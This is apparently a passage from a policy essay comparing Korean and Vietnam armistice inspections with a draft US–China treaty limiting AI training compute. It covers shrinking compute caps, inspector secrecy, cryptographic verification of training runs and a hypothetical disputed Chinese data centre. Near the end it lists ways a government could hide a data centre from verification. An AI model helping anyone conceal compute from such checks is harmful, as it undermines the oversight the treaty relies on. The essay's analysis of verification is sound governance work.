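The Korean rule of piece-for-piece replacement became stricter as technology advanced and old types of weapon went out of use, but a fixed limit on training computation becomes looser as developers learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. If this continued, a run of 10^24 operations three years from now could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 operations today, which is 27 times the limit. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the limit after *t* years would have to be:

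10^24 ÷ 3^*t*

The cap on training compute would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring, in just over four years. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. Their draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training.

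A sudden advance could make the limits obsolete before governments noticed it, whereas gradual progress would at least give some warning. There has been such a jump before. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress.

The draft is easier to change than the Korean armistice, which could be amended only if both commanders agreed. The head of the technical body could lower a computing limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. If either country benefited from the old limit, it could restore it by withholding approval.

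Negotiators could make the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless both powers agreed to stop it, so that a deadlock would leave the stricter rule in force rather than the looser one. The schedule would depend on an uncertain estimate of progress. Without such a provision, deadlock would be a considerably worse problem for AI than it was in Korea.

### Inspectors and secrets

The Korean armistice protected secret weapon designs, so inspectors did not have to see them. An AI inspector might have to examine secret material directly. Before a monitored training run, the draft requires a developer to report all of its training code and data. Inspectors would see the code and data under supervision and could not take data or storage devices out of the building.

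Inspectors could remember what they had read, and Harack and colleagues point out that their memories, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped in a way that both sides can check. A new training method may be simple enough for an engineer to memorize. Each side would see an inspector friendly to the other as a likely spy, and a team from four countries would spread the secret further than a team from two.

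Harack and colleagues discuss banning inspectors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years after they leave the job. In extreme cases, inspectors might have to live for years in a place without outside communications, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. The employment ban alone would make engineers even harder to recruit.

Another suggestion is to let an inspector send out only a yes or no answer to each question. This would protect secrets well, but it would remove most of the value of a minority report, because governments would learn that the inspectors disagreed without learning why. Negotiators would have to decide which facts were safe to include in such a report, such as the number of chips and the total operations performed.

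Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in secure rooms, according to Harack and colleagues. Giving a rival government's inspectors such access would be harder. Even the planned US–China channel for reporting AI incidents will last only if the two governments can protect sensitive information, the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA. AI therefore increases the harm inspectors could do by spying, though computers may also reduce how much they need to see.

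### Where the comparison breaks down

The greatest difference from Korea is that computers can record their own work in a form that both sides can check. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. Both governments examine the equipment in the host's data centre before it is used.
2. As the chips work, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which are codes that fix what the data were without revealing them. Both governments receive the codes.
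3. The host later loads the data into a data centre in a neutral country. Software there confirms that the data match the codes and tests whether the run kept to the rules.
4. Both governments learn the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the data.

At Manpo, the inspectors had to trust papers prepared by the officials they were inspecting. With this system, the codes would expose any change a host later made to the record, and the result would not depend on how anyone voted.

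No existing system does all of this, although Harack and colleagues think current hardware could come close. They expect governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The method would not be enough for AI that uses outside tools such as the internet, and it would give no information about undeclared chips. Harack and colleagues consider a perfect system that covers only 80 per cent of a rival's hardware. How worried a government should be depends on whether the other 20 per cent would be enough for a dangerous project.

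Private companies would also own many of the sites. The Korean inspectors dealt with armies under the commanders who had signed the armistice, but an American or Chinese official might promise access that a company did not want to give. Each country would need laws to compel its companies to grant access, and Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implemented the chemical weapons treaty as a precedent. If a company deceived its own government, the host could want the inspection to succeed, and its inspector might help find the violation.

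The largest data centres are few and hard to hide, which makes them easier to watch than the Korean coast or the jungle in Laos. The models are much harder to control. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's upper limit by mid-2025, and many of these were openly available. Nobody can recall every copy of a model the way an army can withdraw a forbidden aircraft. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers may learn to train large models across many small sites, so inspectors could not safely ignore them.

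Finally, the United States and China have no ceasefire line between them. An AI agreement would need an equivalent of the staged withdrawals in Vietnam, which gave each army a reason to comply. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two powers could gradually move some of their computing to neutral countries at the same pace. A government that left the agreement would then risk losing the chips it had moved, and so would have a reason to comply even when inspectors had found nothing.

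### A disputed data centre

Suppose American satellites detect heat from an undeclared building in western China, and analysts think it contains several thousand AI chips. China says the building is an ordinary factory. The same dispute could just as easily arise with the two countries' roles reversed.

| Design | If the United States asks for an inspection | If China refuses access |
|---|---|---|
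| Two members friendly to each side, deciding by majority | The vote is tied and no team leaves | China does not have to refuse openly; the United States has only its own evidence |
| The same four members and a neutral with a casting vote | The neutral decides | A majority can report the refusal, but has no evidence from inside |
| Either power can send a mixed team, and each inspector's findings go to both governments | The team leaves without a vote | Inspectors can report a dated refusal, but have no evidence from inside |
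| Each power inspects the other | An American team leaves | Washington knows that China refused; other governments have to take its word |

A commission with two members chosen by each side is the worst design for the accuser, because a tied vote blocks the inspection. If the United States accused China, the members China chose could vote against inspecting the building on the ground that the satellite evidence was too weak. They might be right, but without an inspection nobody would find out, and China would not have to explain why it had closed the building to inspectors.

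A neutral member could prevent the tie if it was willing to offend one of the world's two most powerful countries. It might instead seek a compromise by giving China several days' notice or limiting the team to part of the building. India made similar concessions in Vietnam. If the neutral member supported an immediate inspection, its vote would help persuade other governments that the American request was reasonable.

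With a right to send a mixed team, each side could still have a friendly inspector on the team, but neither could veto the inspection. If China opened a building to the team, its own inspector could describe what was there and challenge any American mistake. A similar right to send joint teams existed in Korea, but one side could still frustrate it by not turning up, so the rules would have to let a team set out even if some members stayed away. The rules would also have to let governments share the findings, or other countries would hear only what each power chose to tell them.

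Party-on-party inspection is simpler and needs no neutral state. The Americans could choose inspectors with the right skills and get their report quickly. China could demand the same access to American sites, which would discourage frivolous requests. But each government would be judging its rival, so other countries might not trust its account.

None of the four designs would get inspectors into a site if the host country refused to admit them. The draft would allow officials to watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before access, but China could keep those officials away too. The United States could still use satellites and informants, but Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could put a data centre underground, hide its cooling by releasing heat into a large body of water, or place it in a power plant to disguise its electricity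 use.

A refusal would also not prove that China was training a forbidden model, because the building might contain military computers that China would never show to Americans. Before treating the refusal as evidence of cheating, the United States could offer a narrower check that China would have less excuse to refuse, such as counting the chips without examining what they were doing.

The draft requires the host to admit an approved inspection, so a refusal would break the agreement, but the council would apparently need China's consent to declare a breach. The United States could still act alone, because the draft lets any party with "credible evidence" take protective action, including sabotage or a military strike. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States would have a veto in that review. In 1956 and 1957 the UN Command also acted on its own judgment that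 its opponent had broken an agreement, though it only suspended inspection and arms limits.

A milder response would be for the American inspectors to refuse to approve new training runs in China until the building was open, since inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored run. The draft does not mention using approval this way, and China could retaliate by blocking American runs. Refusing approval would put little pressure on a government that was already training its best models in secret, but more on one that still wanted to use its declared data centres.
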